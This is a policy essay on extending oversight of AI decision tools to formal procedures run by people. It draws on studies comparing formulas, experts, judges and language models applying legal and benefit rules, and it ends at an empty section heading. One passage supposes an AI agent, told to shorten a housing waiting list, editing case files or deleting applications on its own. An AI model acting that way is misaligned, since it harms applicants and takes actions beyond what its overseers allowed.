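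The argument about speed is harder to answer. A clerk who misreads an item may get through a few dozen files before someone complains, while a program can send 20,000 wrong letters overnight. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) recommends that policymakers look at how, when and why AI changes the way people do things. Here, that would mean extra duties, such as a trial run on a small batch, for procedures that can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Australia's Robodebt scheme for recovering welfare payments is an obvious case for testing how much speed matters.

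People may also notice when a rule gives an absurd result. Suppose a tenant was evicted because she fell behind on her rent while in a coma. A spreadsheet would deduct three points for the eviction, but a sensible clerk with the power to override it would ignore the eviction. Researchers at the UNSW Allens Hub worry that governments will write laws so that computers can administer them, at the expense of fairness, and they give the UK's Universal Credit as an example. They want officials to keep some discretion for vulnerable people, and sometimes a manual process. If people reliably catch absurd results, a rule is safer when people apply it, and lawmakers could reasonably exempt it from oversight.

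But the clerk may notice and do nothing, because she has no power to override the procedure or because her manager counts every departure against her. A clerk who can override it to help one family can also use that power to pass over another. Illinois officials were selling parole before the state had a table. Outsiders can't tell a merciful override from a biased or corrupt one without a record of both. So human discretion is itself a reason to cover procedures that people run, though it may justify only a duty to record each override and the reason for it.

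### Moving to paper or adding a signature

A company can already round a regression's coefficients into a points table in the hope that the result no longer counts as AI in the EU. A small office might go further and run the procedure on paper to avoid oversight. A benefits agency with a million claims would not, because checking the three-factor fraud profile by hand, at five minutes a claim, would take about 83,000 hours, or 49 people working full time for a year.

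Using a person only to approve the software's results is much cheaper. At ten seconds per claim, approving a million claims takes about 2,800 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year. The approvals contribute almost nothing to the decisions, but the decisions are arguably no longer "solely" automated.

Lawmakers and judges can address this kind of evasion without covering procedures done on paper. In SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered how heavily the bank relied on the credit score, and Colorado's legislators covered any output that materially influences a decision. The risk of evasion is therefore a good argument against laws that cover only full automation, but a much weaker argument for covering procedures that people carry out by hand.

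A better argument for covering procedures that clerks run is that treating them differently is unfair even if nobody is evading the rules. UNSW Allens Hub describes the reverse problem in legal services, where professional rules bind lawyers but not other people who sell legal software to the public. Its researchers think similar rules should apply whoever provides the service, because otherwise the law favours the unregulated seller. In housing, if only trained models bring legal duties, a city has a reason to keep clerks working by hand even where a model would make fewer mistakes.

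### Whether wider oversight would work

Oversight of procedures that people run would cover many ordinary written rules, such as a library's table of fines or a school's rule for admitting children by date of birth. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, described AI as pattern matching and advanced statistics, and objected to general AI regulation because "We didn't regulate statistics." The objection is even stronger against a scope based on procedures, which would cover plain addition as well.

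The usual answer is to add a threshold of importance, so that the law covers formal procedures for decisions about housing, jobs, credit or liberty but not library fines. That helps a great deal, but the law would still cover income limits set by statute. It would be odd to make an agency validate those limits, since they are political choices and voters can punish the legislators who made them. But exempting everything in a statute would go too far, because a legislature could then shield a bad risk score from review by enacting it.

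Covering procedures that people run could also burden small organisations. Verfassungsblog's *Automated Decision-Making and the Challenge of Implementing Existing Laws* (2023) warns that complicated data protection rules have hurt small and medium-sized firms and helped large ones. The size of the burden depends on the duty. A housing association with 40 applicants a year can publish its points table for almost nothing, but a statistical validation study would be expensive and, with so few cases, would show very little.

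The wording of the duties matters as well. Researchers at the UNSW Allens Hub favour technology-neutral law but don't think perfect neutrality is possible. A requirement that cars be "safe" is neutral but too vague to be effective. A maximum stopping time looks neutral, yet it counts against a car that brakes more slowly but detects hazards sooner. Similarly, a duty to publish "the weights" would suit a points table or a regression, but an applicant would learn nothing from a language model's billions of weights.

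In *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State*, Zalnieriute (2023) doubts that such safeguards achieve much. She argues that audits, checklists and impact assessments allow organisations to comply in name only, and that the paperwork makes harmful policies look legitimate. She points to 26 studies of European and US privacy laws, none of which found a meaningful effect on people's privacy. Her criticism applies equally to AI laws and broader ones, so it doesn't favour limiting oversight to machines. It does suggest that extending weak duties to paper tables would mostly add paperwork. A regulator with the power to remove the eviction item from the table would help the applicant more than another assessment would.

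Haim is also sceptical of outside control, arguing that legislation and lawsuits have mostly failed to make mass benefit decisions more accurate or consistent, while agencies' internal efforts have often done better. He warns that external law "crowds out" internal rules, and his example of an unemployment agency shows how it could. If the agency's algorithm binds its staff, a court might treat it as a legislative rule, which requires public notice and comment. If the algorithm is only guidance, the agency can change it easily and need not publish the documentation. An agency that wants to stay flexible therefore has a reason to keep its methods informal.

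The most serious objection to a procedure-based scope is that it puts a burden on writing rules down. A city could avoid the new duties by replacing its points table with a general standard such as "families in greatest need." Applicants could then no longer check their totals, and they would have no assurance that another official would reach the same answer.

One way to reduce the risk is to keep the duties so light that no one would give up a useful table to avoid them. Another is to put duties on unwritten judgment as well. The US employment guidelines cover tests and other ways of choosing staff, so an employer gains little by replacing a test with impressions. The drawbacks are that light duties leave out most validation, and a law also covering unwritten judgment bases its scope on the consequences of decisions.

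### Human judgment as an algorithm

Coglianese and Lai seem to offer supporters of coverage an easy argument, because they hold that human judgment is itself algorithmic. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, they define an algorithm as a series of steps used to reach a result, which includes cooking recipes as well as computer programs. They argue that the algorithms behind human decisions are already complex, inscrutable and prone to bias. Working memory can handle only a handful of variables at once, officials get tired, and groups fall into groupthink. If all this is true, it looks arbitrary to exempt a decision from oversight because no computer was involved.

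This argument would justify covering more than formal procedures. The official who reads the files and picks a family without any table is also running an algorithm in Coglianese and Lai's sense, and probably a worse one. If the potential for harm justifies oversight, her decision needs it at least as much as the clerk's. The scope of oversight would then depend on a decision's consequences rather than on whether it follows a formal procedure. Coglianese and Lai don't propose a legal scope themselves. They advise agencies to compare a digital system with the human process it would replace, and to validate that it is an improvement.

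Distinguishing formal procedures from officials' unwritten judgment can still be defended on practical grounds. An inspector can publish a formal procedure, rerun last year's cases through it and correct a bad item for everybody. With unwritten judgment, the inspector has to rely on officials' reasons, appeals and statistics about outcomes instead. This difference determines which oversight tools will work, but not whether a decision needs oversight. The distinction is also blurry, since an official who never houses a family with a past eviction is following a fixed rule, even if she has never written it down.

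### Instead of AI rules, or as well as them

Some critics of AI laws want general rules instead. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers must not try to keep up with technology, because forecasts are unreliable and early legislation invites biased enforcement and regulatory capture. The Verfassungsblog article on existing laws is more tentative, calling for better enforcement of data protection, discrimination and human rights law "at least in addition to" new laws, and perhaps instead of them.

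The four premises cover only decisions that people or machines make under a rule, so they can't justify dropping AI regulations that deal with something else. Unlike a points table, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different kinds of task) might help somebody attack a computer network or develop a biological weapon. An AI agent can also take a series of actions that no person chose individually. If a housing office told an agent to shorten the waiting list, it might write to landlords, edit case files or delete applications that looked like duplicates. There would be no fixed rule for an inspector to read, and no clerk doing the same thing by hand.

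Currie, Leimeister and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that general legal principles are not enough, and that AI's opacity, autonomy and systemic risks demand rules of their own. They are only partly right about opacity, since duties designed for opaque systems can be added to duties that suit every procedure. Their case on autonomy is much stronger. US bank regulators currently distinguish autonomous AI from other procedures in their April 2026 guidance, which covers a credit regression even if an analyst works it out by hand but excludes agentic AI altogether.

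The proposal is therefore defensible as an addition to rules on dangerous capabilities and agents, but not as a replacement for them. A general law could replace the AI-specific one for points tables and risk scores, with extra duties for procedures that are opaque, change often or decide very many cases.

### The factual claims in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts:

- **Accuracy.** Supporters of a procedure-based scope expect formulas that a person could work out by hand to do nearly as well as complex models. If so, a paper procedure can be as influential as a trained model, and organisations have less excuse for using an opaque one.
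- **The executor.** Supporters also expect the same rule to produce much the same results, and much the same complaints, whether a person or a machine applies it. If people apply it very differently, a test of the rule alone will miss a lot.
- **Overrides.** Opponents count on officials to notice absurd results and correct them. It matters how often officials depart from a rule, whether the outcomes improve, and which groups benefit.
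- **Scale.** Opponents expect a bad rule to do much less harm in human hands because staff are slow. That would be wrong if hand-run rules have harmed large numbers of people for years without anyone stopping them.
- **Avoidance.** Each side predicts a different escape. Supporters expect organisations to hide behind paper and signatures, while opponents expect them to abandon written rules.
- **Workability.** Laws that already apply with or without a machine should show whether regulators can enforce such duties at a reasonable cost, and whether the duties change any decisions.

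## How accurate simple formulas are compared with experts and machine learning

If paper formulas predict about as well as trained models, both will be wrong about similar numbers of people, so lawmakers can't use accuracy as a reason to cover the models and exempt the formulas. Researchers have tested the accuracy of experts, formulas and machine learning by comparing their predictions for the same cases with what happened.

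### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the early comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He concluded that formulas predicted outcomes such as a graduate student's later ratings better than experienced people did. Twenty-five years later, Dawes wrote in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that he could find no study in which experts did better than a formula using the same information.

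Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. By their count, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the experts were more accurate in 8. They attributed those eight results to chance and to experts having more information than the formula. In 2000, Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis, which pooled the studies' results and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas usually do at least as well as experts, but the many ties mean they often do no better.

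Dawes thinks this is because people are good at choosing and coding information but bad at combining it. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features they had coded did predict survival. Doctors were still needed to read the biopsies.

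### Equal weights

Dawes also found that the weights in a formula matter little. The table gives correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The last column is for a regression tested on cases not used to fit it.

| What people predicted | People, on average | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
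| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The judges were 29 clinical psychologists in the first row, 80 other graduate students in the second and an admissions committee in the third. The committee's figure is uncertain because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

Equal weighting works only if the items are on a common scale and each one counts in the right direction. When both conditions hold, different weights tend to produce similar rankings. Suppose one formula counts test scores double and another counts grades double. Even if scores and grades are unrelated, the two formulas' results correlate at 0.80. A regression fitted to a small sample also picks up chance patterns in that sample. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per item before expecting regression to do better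 than equal weights. The psychiatric study had 78 patients per item, and there regression clearly did better.

If a bank's managers picked sensible items, their lending table may predict almost as well as one that statisticians derived from past loans. This makes it harder to justify rules that, like the US bank guidance, depend on where a formula's weights came from.

None of these formulas was very accurate, however. A dean told Dawes that raising a correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 was not much of an improvement, because "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that much of what the formulas failed to predict might be impossible to predict by any method.

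### COMPAS and two facts about a defendant

COMPAS, the commercial tool for scoring defendants, is a more recent test case. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, COMPAS uses a 137-item questionnaire and gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared its predictions with those of 400 people recruited online. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

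The participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS 65%. When Dressel and Farid pooled the participants' answers, accuracy rose to 67%, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). They also fitted a logistic regression to the seven facts in the descriptions, which was right 66.6% of the time, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* A formula using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 66% of the time, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. Each method misjudged roughly one defendant in three.

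Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that its risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs. This corrects the popular claim that a formula using two facts matched one using 137. It also means the study compared two short formulas, so it is weak evidence about machine learning. Equivant also objected that nobody had tested the two-item formula on data from elsewhere. This objection is reasonable, because a formula fitted to one county's records has an advantage there over a tool designed for use across the country.

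The result for untrained people is less certain. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues pointed out in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the participants saw only facts known to predict reoffending and learned after each guess whether they were right. Judges read files full of irrelevant detail and rarely find out whether the person reoffended.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of data. On the original data they got much the same result, with people 64% accurate, COMPAS 65% and their own logistic regression 68%. In predicting whether police would arrest a defendant again for a violent crime, which happened in 11% of cases, COMPAS and the regression were both right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it.

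Predicting that nobody would be arrested also gives 89%, so it is more informative to compare how well each method ranks people by risk. In another data set, of 1,954 people in a southwestern state, participants without feedback read fuller descriptions. The half they considered riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison. The riskiest half according to LSI-R, an established scoring tool, included 74%, and the regression's included 80%. So the older finding that formulas do better than people holds up, and again a plain regression was enough.

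Overall accuracy doesn't show who bears the errors. *Algorithmic fairness* (2025) recounts an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Chicago Policy Review notes that the two-item formula was almost identical to COMPAS in bias as well as accuracy. A person applying that formula by hand would therefore produce much the same disparity.

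Holsinger and colleagues reply that different arrest rates make such gaps mathematically unavoidable if a score means the same thing for both groups. Suppose police arrest 50 of 100 people in one group again and 30 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 30 in the second, and 60% of its flags are correct in both. It wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not arrested again (40%), but only 12 of 70 in the second (17%). The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't settle whether the gap is acceptable. The outcome in these data is also arrest, which depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest.

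### Turning a regression into points

Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, describe a simple way to round a regression into a points table. Divide each weight by the largest one, multiply by the maximum number of points allowed, and round to a whole number:

points = round(*M* × weight ÷ largest weight)

Here *M* is the maximum, and "largest" ignores minus signs. Suppose a prison service has fitted a regression to predict whether police will arrest a released prisoner again within two years. With invented weights and a maximum of 3 points, the conversion looks like this:

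| Item | Regression weight | Weight × 3 ÷ 1.10 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more previous convictions | 1.10 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Under 25 at release | 0.80 | 2.18 | 2 |
| No job arranged | 0.50 | 1.36 | 1 |

The regression also adds a constant of −1.5 to everyone's sum. The points table can leave this out because it doesn't affect the ranking.

A 22-year-old with one conviction and no job has a sum of −1.5 + 0.80 + 0.50 = −0.2, which the regression's S-shaped curve converts to a 45% chance of arrest. A 40-year-old with four convictions and a job waiting has a sum of −0.4, or 40%. The table gives both people 3 points, so it ranks them equally. It ranks all the other combinations exactly as the regression does.

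Suppose there are 800 prisoners, 100 with each of the eight possible combinations, and the regression's probabilities are correct. Police will rearrest about 347 of them. If the service can closely supervise only 400 people, the 400 that the regression rates riskiest will include about 228 of the 347. The 400 chosen by the points table, with a lottery among those with 3 points, will include about 226.

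The area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of ranking, gives a similar result. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%. In this example, rounding lowers the AUC from 69.0% to 68.9%.

Real data give similar results. Jung and colleagues tried the method on 22 public data sets, on subjects from credit approval to heart disease, and rounding lowered AUC by less than one percentage point. Tables with at most five items did about as well as regressions that used every available item. But a random forest, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, had an average AUC of 92%, against 87% for the short tables, meaning it ranked 8 pairs in 100 wrongly and the tables ranked 13 wrongly. That difference is large enough that "on par", the phrase Jung and colleagues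 use in their summary, overstates how well the tables did.

In the main case study, on bail decisions, a simple table was almost as accurate as machine learning. The table, built from 165,000 cases of nonviolent offences, scores defendants on their age and the number of court dates they have missed. A 22-year-old who has missed one date gets 6 points for age and 6 for the missed date, for a total of 12. A 35-year-old with the same record gets 2 and 6, for a total of 8. If judges released everyone below 10.5 points without bail, the 35-year-old would be released and the 22-year-old would have to post bail.

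Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed a court date. Jung and colleagues estimate that the table would have released 84%, with 13.6% of all defendants missing court. A random forest using 64 facts about each case did almost exactly as well.

These are estimates because nobody knows what a defendant would have done if a judge had released him instead of setting bail. Jung and colleagues predicted the missing outcomes from other cases, but the judges may have noticed something that the records left out. To test how much this could matter, Jung and colleagues assumed a hidden trait that doubled a defendant's odds of release and also doubled or halved his odds of missing court. This typically changed the estimates by half a percentage point, and tripling the odds changed them by about one point. These results are reassuring unless the judges noticed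 something with a stronger effect. Lenders have the same problem because applicants they refused have no repayment record.

The estimate also assumes that judges would always follow the table. A score's effect on actual decisions also depends on when judges override it, which a comparison of predictions can't measure.

### Predicting how families will fare

The short tables did worse than machine learning on the 22 public data sets, and machine learning might do much better with richer data about people. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge. They gave researchers 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 US families, covering the child's life from birth to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family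 had been evicted. The organisers released the outcomes for half of the families and withheld the rest to score the predictions.

160 teams submitted valid entries, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored each entry by its R², where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only somewhat better than a regression that used four items: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status, her education, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it.

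The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. For eviction, the teams made their largest errors on the families that landlords did evict, the ones a housing agency would most want to find. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025) notes that these families made up only 6% of the data the teams used to build their models. It also warns that R² is hard to compare between common and rare outcomes, so the scores shouldn't be used to rank events by how hard they are to predict.

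These results support Dawes's suspicion that some outcomes are hard to predict by any method. They also mean an agency can't assume that a complex model avoids the weaknesses of its old points table. The agency needs to validate either one before relying on it to decide which families get help.

### Where modern models do better

The 2017 challenge tested models on survey answers and assessments that researchers had already coded as variables, but language models can work directly from what people write. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a British study of children born in one week of 1958. At age 11, the children wrote essays of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram used a language model to turn each essay into 1,536 numbers representing its meaning, added measures of vocabulary, grammar and readability, and trained a combination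 of machine learning methods on the result.

The essays alone predicted how much education the children had completed by age 33 with an R² of 0.26. Their parents' education gave only 0.12. A regression on a fuller set of family background items reached 0.18, and applying machine learning to the same items raised this only to 0.19. The gain came from the essays, and a clerk with a points table could not have achieved it. Counting the words in an essay predicted far less than the full analysis.

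Teachers who knew the children rated their knowledge, schoolwork and behaviour, and these ratings predicted education slightly better than the essays did, with an R² of 0.29. A simple linear formula predicted education from the ratings about as well as machine learning did. Combining the essays, the ratings and genetic data raised the R² to 0.38. So a formula worked out on paper can still compete when someone has coded the right facts, but an agency with 10,000 letters from strangers has nobody like a teacher to supply them.

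Images pose the same problem for paper formulas. Jung and colleagues left image recognition out of their 22 data sets because a person can't sensibly add up pixels. In the Hodgkin's study, doctors had to read the biopsies before a formula could use them. A modern image model can do that reading itself, and a points table that works from the raw image isn't a realistic alternative.

This weakens one part of the case for a procedure-based scope. For a bail or credit score built from a few recorded facts, an organisation needs to show why it uses an opaque model when a short table might do as well. For scans and free text, the model's extra accuracy can often justify using it, with additional checks on how it processes the material. That accuracy doesn't justify exempting a paper table that another agency uses, because it doesn't reduce the table's mistakes.

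## Experiments on who or what applies the same procedure

Supporters of a procedure-based scope expect a rule to give much the same results whether a person or a machine applies it. Testing this requires keeping the rule and the case file the same and changing only who or what applies the rule.

### Fifty judges and the same files

Some disagreement is to be expected even when people make all the decisions, and an experiment shows how large it can be when they have no formal procedure. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states the Second Circuit covers, agreed to sentence the same defendants on paper. Federal judges had no sentencing grid then. Each week for six weeks, the judges received five presentence reports, which are probation officers' accounts of the crime and the defendant's background.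 Twenty of the reports came from real, fairly ordinary cases, with names and places changed.

The table shows the sentences in four of those cases, leaving out fines and any probation after prison.

| Case | Harshest | Sixth harshest | Middle | Sixth mildest | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion or racketeering | 20 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years | 15 years | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
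| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | 4 years' probation |
| Non-narcotic drug dealing | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | 5 years' probation | 2 years' probation |

In the extortion case, the harshest and mildest sentences were 17 years apart, and the harshest also included a $65,000 fine. Parole would have narrowed the gap, since the defendant would have become eligible for release after 6 years and 8 months under the harshest sentence and after one year under the mildest. But parole doesn't help a defendant who is sent to prison when another judge would have chosen probation, and in 16 of the 20 cases the judges disagreed about whether to imprison the defendant.

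Partridge and Eldridge found very few judges who were consistently harsh or consistently lenient, so correcting a few eccentric judges would probably not have fixed the disparity. Almost every judge was severe in some cases and mild in others, with no pattern that they could find. Long experience on the bench didn't reduce the disparity either. They also sent out ten further reports, each in two versions that differed in one respect, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. The judges disagreed about how to treat some of these factors, but settling those disagreements would have done little to reduce the spread. A rule covering only the factors that judges openly argue about would probably have left most of the disparity in place.

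The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, and may have thought less carefully than they do in court. To check for this, Partridge and Eldridge looked separately at experienced judges sentencing familiar kinds of crime, who should have been least affected, and found about as much disagreement.

### Two sides, one scoring tool

Experts can favour the side they believe hired them even when they use a scoring tool that should make their ratings more consistent. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders on two widely used risk tools. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, with an effect size (*d*) of up to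 0.85.

The measure *d* expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores are spread:

*d* = (prosecution average − defence average) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the defence experts give an offender 20 points on average and the prosecution experts give him 23.4, with a standard deviation of 4 in both groups. Then *d* is 0.85. If a score of 24 or more counts as high risk and the scores follow a bell curve, 16% of the defence experts and 44% of the prosecution experts will rate him high risk.

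Experts have more room to favor the side paying them when a tool's items require judgment. A tool that uses only the offender's age and number of convictions leaves very little room, because two scorers reading the same file should agree regardless of who pays them. To score an item such as lack of remorse, however, the expert has to weigh ambiguous evidence. One extra point on each of four doubtful items would raise an offender's score from 20 to the cutoff of 24, and the expert could defend each point.

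Most of the housing table is factual, but a clerk whose manager wants a shorter waiting list might start treating every landlord's notice as an eviction. Validating the table wouldn't reveal this. The city could check for it by giving the same files to scorers under different pressures, as Murrie and colleagues did. This kind of bias doesn't require a computer, so a law that covers only procedures run by machines would miss it.

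### One legal rule for judges and a language model

Some rules leave even less to interpret. In an experiment reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann 2022), 61 federal judges had 50 minutes each to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. A passenger had suffered severe injuries while her friend was driving, and a court had assessed damages of $750,000 for her pain, disfigurement and loss of enjoyment of life. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The friends lived in one of these states and crashed in the other.

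Some judges had to apply Wyoming's rule, a single-item formal procedure that uses the law of the state where the accident happened. Others had to apply South Dakota's standard, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived. They also varied which state was which, and whether the driver or the passenger was the more sympathetic character (for example, a paramedic rather than a drug dealer), making eight versions in all.

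In a 2025 test reported in *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, the same papers the judges had received, word for word. They ran each version 25 times. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it 52% of the time.

| What the law required | Sympathetic passenger | Sympathetic driver |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming rule, no cap | 100% | 75% |
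| Wyoming rule, cap | 33% | 100% |
| South Dakota standard, no cap | 54% | 75% |
| South Dakota standard, cap | 18% | 33% |

Each version had only seven or eight judges on average, so the result for any single version means little. With each version weighted equally, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule and 45% under the standard. Klerman and Spamann consider this weak evidence, at best, that rules constrain judges more than standards do.

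The 52% figure probably understates how well the judges did. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard requires judges to apply the law of the friends' home state, because judges must also consider where the injury happened and where the parties' relationship was centred. A judge who chose the other state's law may have been using her discretion under the standard. Judges have no such discretion under Wyoming's one-sentence rule, so the fairer comparison is 77% with 100%, which is still a surprisingly large gap for such a simple rule.

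Posner and Saran offer two explanations for the departures. Some judges got a fact wrong, most often the state where the passenger lived. Others may have thought the cap unjust to a badly injured woman. The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. That gap gives some support to people who count on officials to soften a harsh rule. But most of the judges' written opinions didn't mention what the cap would cost the passenger, so a reader couldn't have told whether a judge had departed from the law out of mercy or had misread the file.

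Written reasons were no more informative in an earlier experiment. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges an appeal in a war crimes case. They varied the precedent and the defendant's character, which has no obvious legal relevance. The defendant's character had a large effect on the decisions, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy and never mentioned his character.

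Posner and Saran (2026) repeated this experiment in *Judge AI* with an older model, GPT-4o. When the precedent favoured conviction, the judges upheld an unrepentant defendant's conviction every time but a remorseful defendant's only 40% of the time. GPT-4o upheld 96% and 100% respectively, close to the results of 91 law students who had read the same case. The precedent wasn't binding, so the judges broke no rule by ignoring it. A duty to give reasons would not have exposed the influence of the defendant's character. Changing only the defendant in the case file did expose it, and an auditor can run the same test on clerks or software.

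### When the machine makes the same mistake every time

Not every language model matched GPT-5's perfect record. On the car accident case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 92% of the time, GPT-4o 90%, and o4-mini 79%. Two models scored 50%, slightly worse than the judges. One of these, GPT-4.1, followed South Dakota's standard in every run and Wyoming's rule in none. Posner and Saran suspect that it applied the law of the friends' home state regardless of its instructions.

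GPT-4.1 was entirely predictable, even though its score of 50% looks like coin-flipping. If Wyoming's courts had used it, they would have decided every case of this kind wrongly. Human judges applying the rule would have made fewer mistakes, and an unlucky litigant could have hoped for a different judge. But an auditor could have found GPT-4.1's mistake with a handful of test cases, and correcting it would have corrected every later decision.

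The 200 runs are also weaker evidence than 200 judges would be because, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, running one model again is more like asking the same person twice than asking someone else. The runs show that GPT-5 was consistent on eight versions of one dispute. Older models have been much less consistent on other legal questions. In work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, which Posner and Saran cite, some models changed their answer to the same question in up to half of the disputes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compares the sentences that models and 123 retired judges gave in two invented cases of rape and violence, and finds that the models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'.

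Benefit rules are harder than the Wyoming rule because they often contain exceptions to exceptions. The city might deduct three points for an eviction unless illness caused the arrears, and still deduct them if the tenant turned down a payment plan. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on 225 cases under rules of this kind, some from UK immigration law and some invented. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Simpson and his colleagues then ran the seven failed cases ten times each, and the model was wrong all 70 times. In all seven cases, it had refused someone who qualified.

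More detailed instructions reduced wrongful refusals from seven to four, but the model now wrongly approved 20 applicants, and its accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%. A month later, without the new instructions, its error rate on the same set was down to 1.5%, although the model's name hadn't changed. An agency that had tested the model in March would have had no notice that its results were out of date. Retesting only after an announced change would have missed this one, so the agency would need to rerun a fixed set of test cases regularly.

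Simpson and colleagues have a commercial interest in the comparison because their company makes a rival product. In their system, a language model drafts the rules as code, people check the code, and conventional software applies it to each case. They report that the system got all 225 cases right, but the rules it applied were also the answer key. Its advantage over the language models on 949 cases from an outside set of legal tasks is better evidence.

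*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examines a set of 300 tax calculations that researchers use to test language models. The audit found that the program behind the official answers wrongly let one line of the tax form go below zero. Correcting this changed 27 answers, enough to move a model's score by as much as nine percentage points in either direction. The conventional program that researchers had treated as the standard had therefore misapplied a written rule. Older results on tax need some caution for this reason, and also because the models have changed. In July 2025, Bock, Molisee and colleagues found in *TaxCalcBench* that the best models could correctly complete fewer than a third of a set of simplified federal returns.

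Having a model write the program once, instead of deciding every case, avoids much of the inconsistency. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* tested this with US food and health benefits and found that models wrote better code when the instructions were detailed and the policy was simple. It still called for people to review the results. The finished program would be as repeatable as a spreadsheet. Oddly, the EU's AI Act might cover a program whose rules a model had drafted but exempt an identical one that a civil servant had typed by hand.

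All of these tests gave the machine a rule to follow. Without one, a language model may depart widely from the official procedure. *Street-Level AI* (2025) reports virtually no correlation between models' rankings of households in need of housing and the scores that housing agencies use. The official scores didn't predict caseworkers' decisions well either, and for families and young people, neither those scores nor the models' rankings predicted who received intensive help.

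### People with a recommendation in front of them

Officials often make decisions with someone else's recommendation in front of them. In the Second Circuit experiment, the reports carried recommendations from James E. Miller, a chief probation officer whom Partridge and Eldridge had invented. The judges paid him very little attention, though they might have listened more to an officer they knew. Still, a recommendation in the file does not necessarily control the decision.

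Benefit caseworkers may be more willing to take advice, since many of their questions have a definite answer. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. However, the best model in October scored only 77% on Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), a test of help with the US food benefit SNAP. *SNAP scenarios*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, provides realistic questions for studying how a chatbot's accuracy affects a caseworker's. Auditors who check SNAP decisions for errors helped write the questions, and at least two auditors reviewed each answer.

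Suppose a caseworker puts 1,000 questions to a chatbot that is right 77% of the time. If she accepts every answer, she passes on 230 wrong ones. If she corrects half of those, 115 remain. But if she also replaces one in ten of the 770 correct answers with a wrong one, she adds 77 errors, for a total of 192. Her review has then prevented only 38 errors. Laws that impose lighter duties when a person reviews the output depend on that person being good at both catching wrong answers and leaving right ones alone.

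### Whether people will accept the same result from a machine

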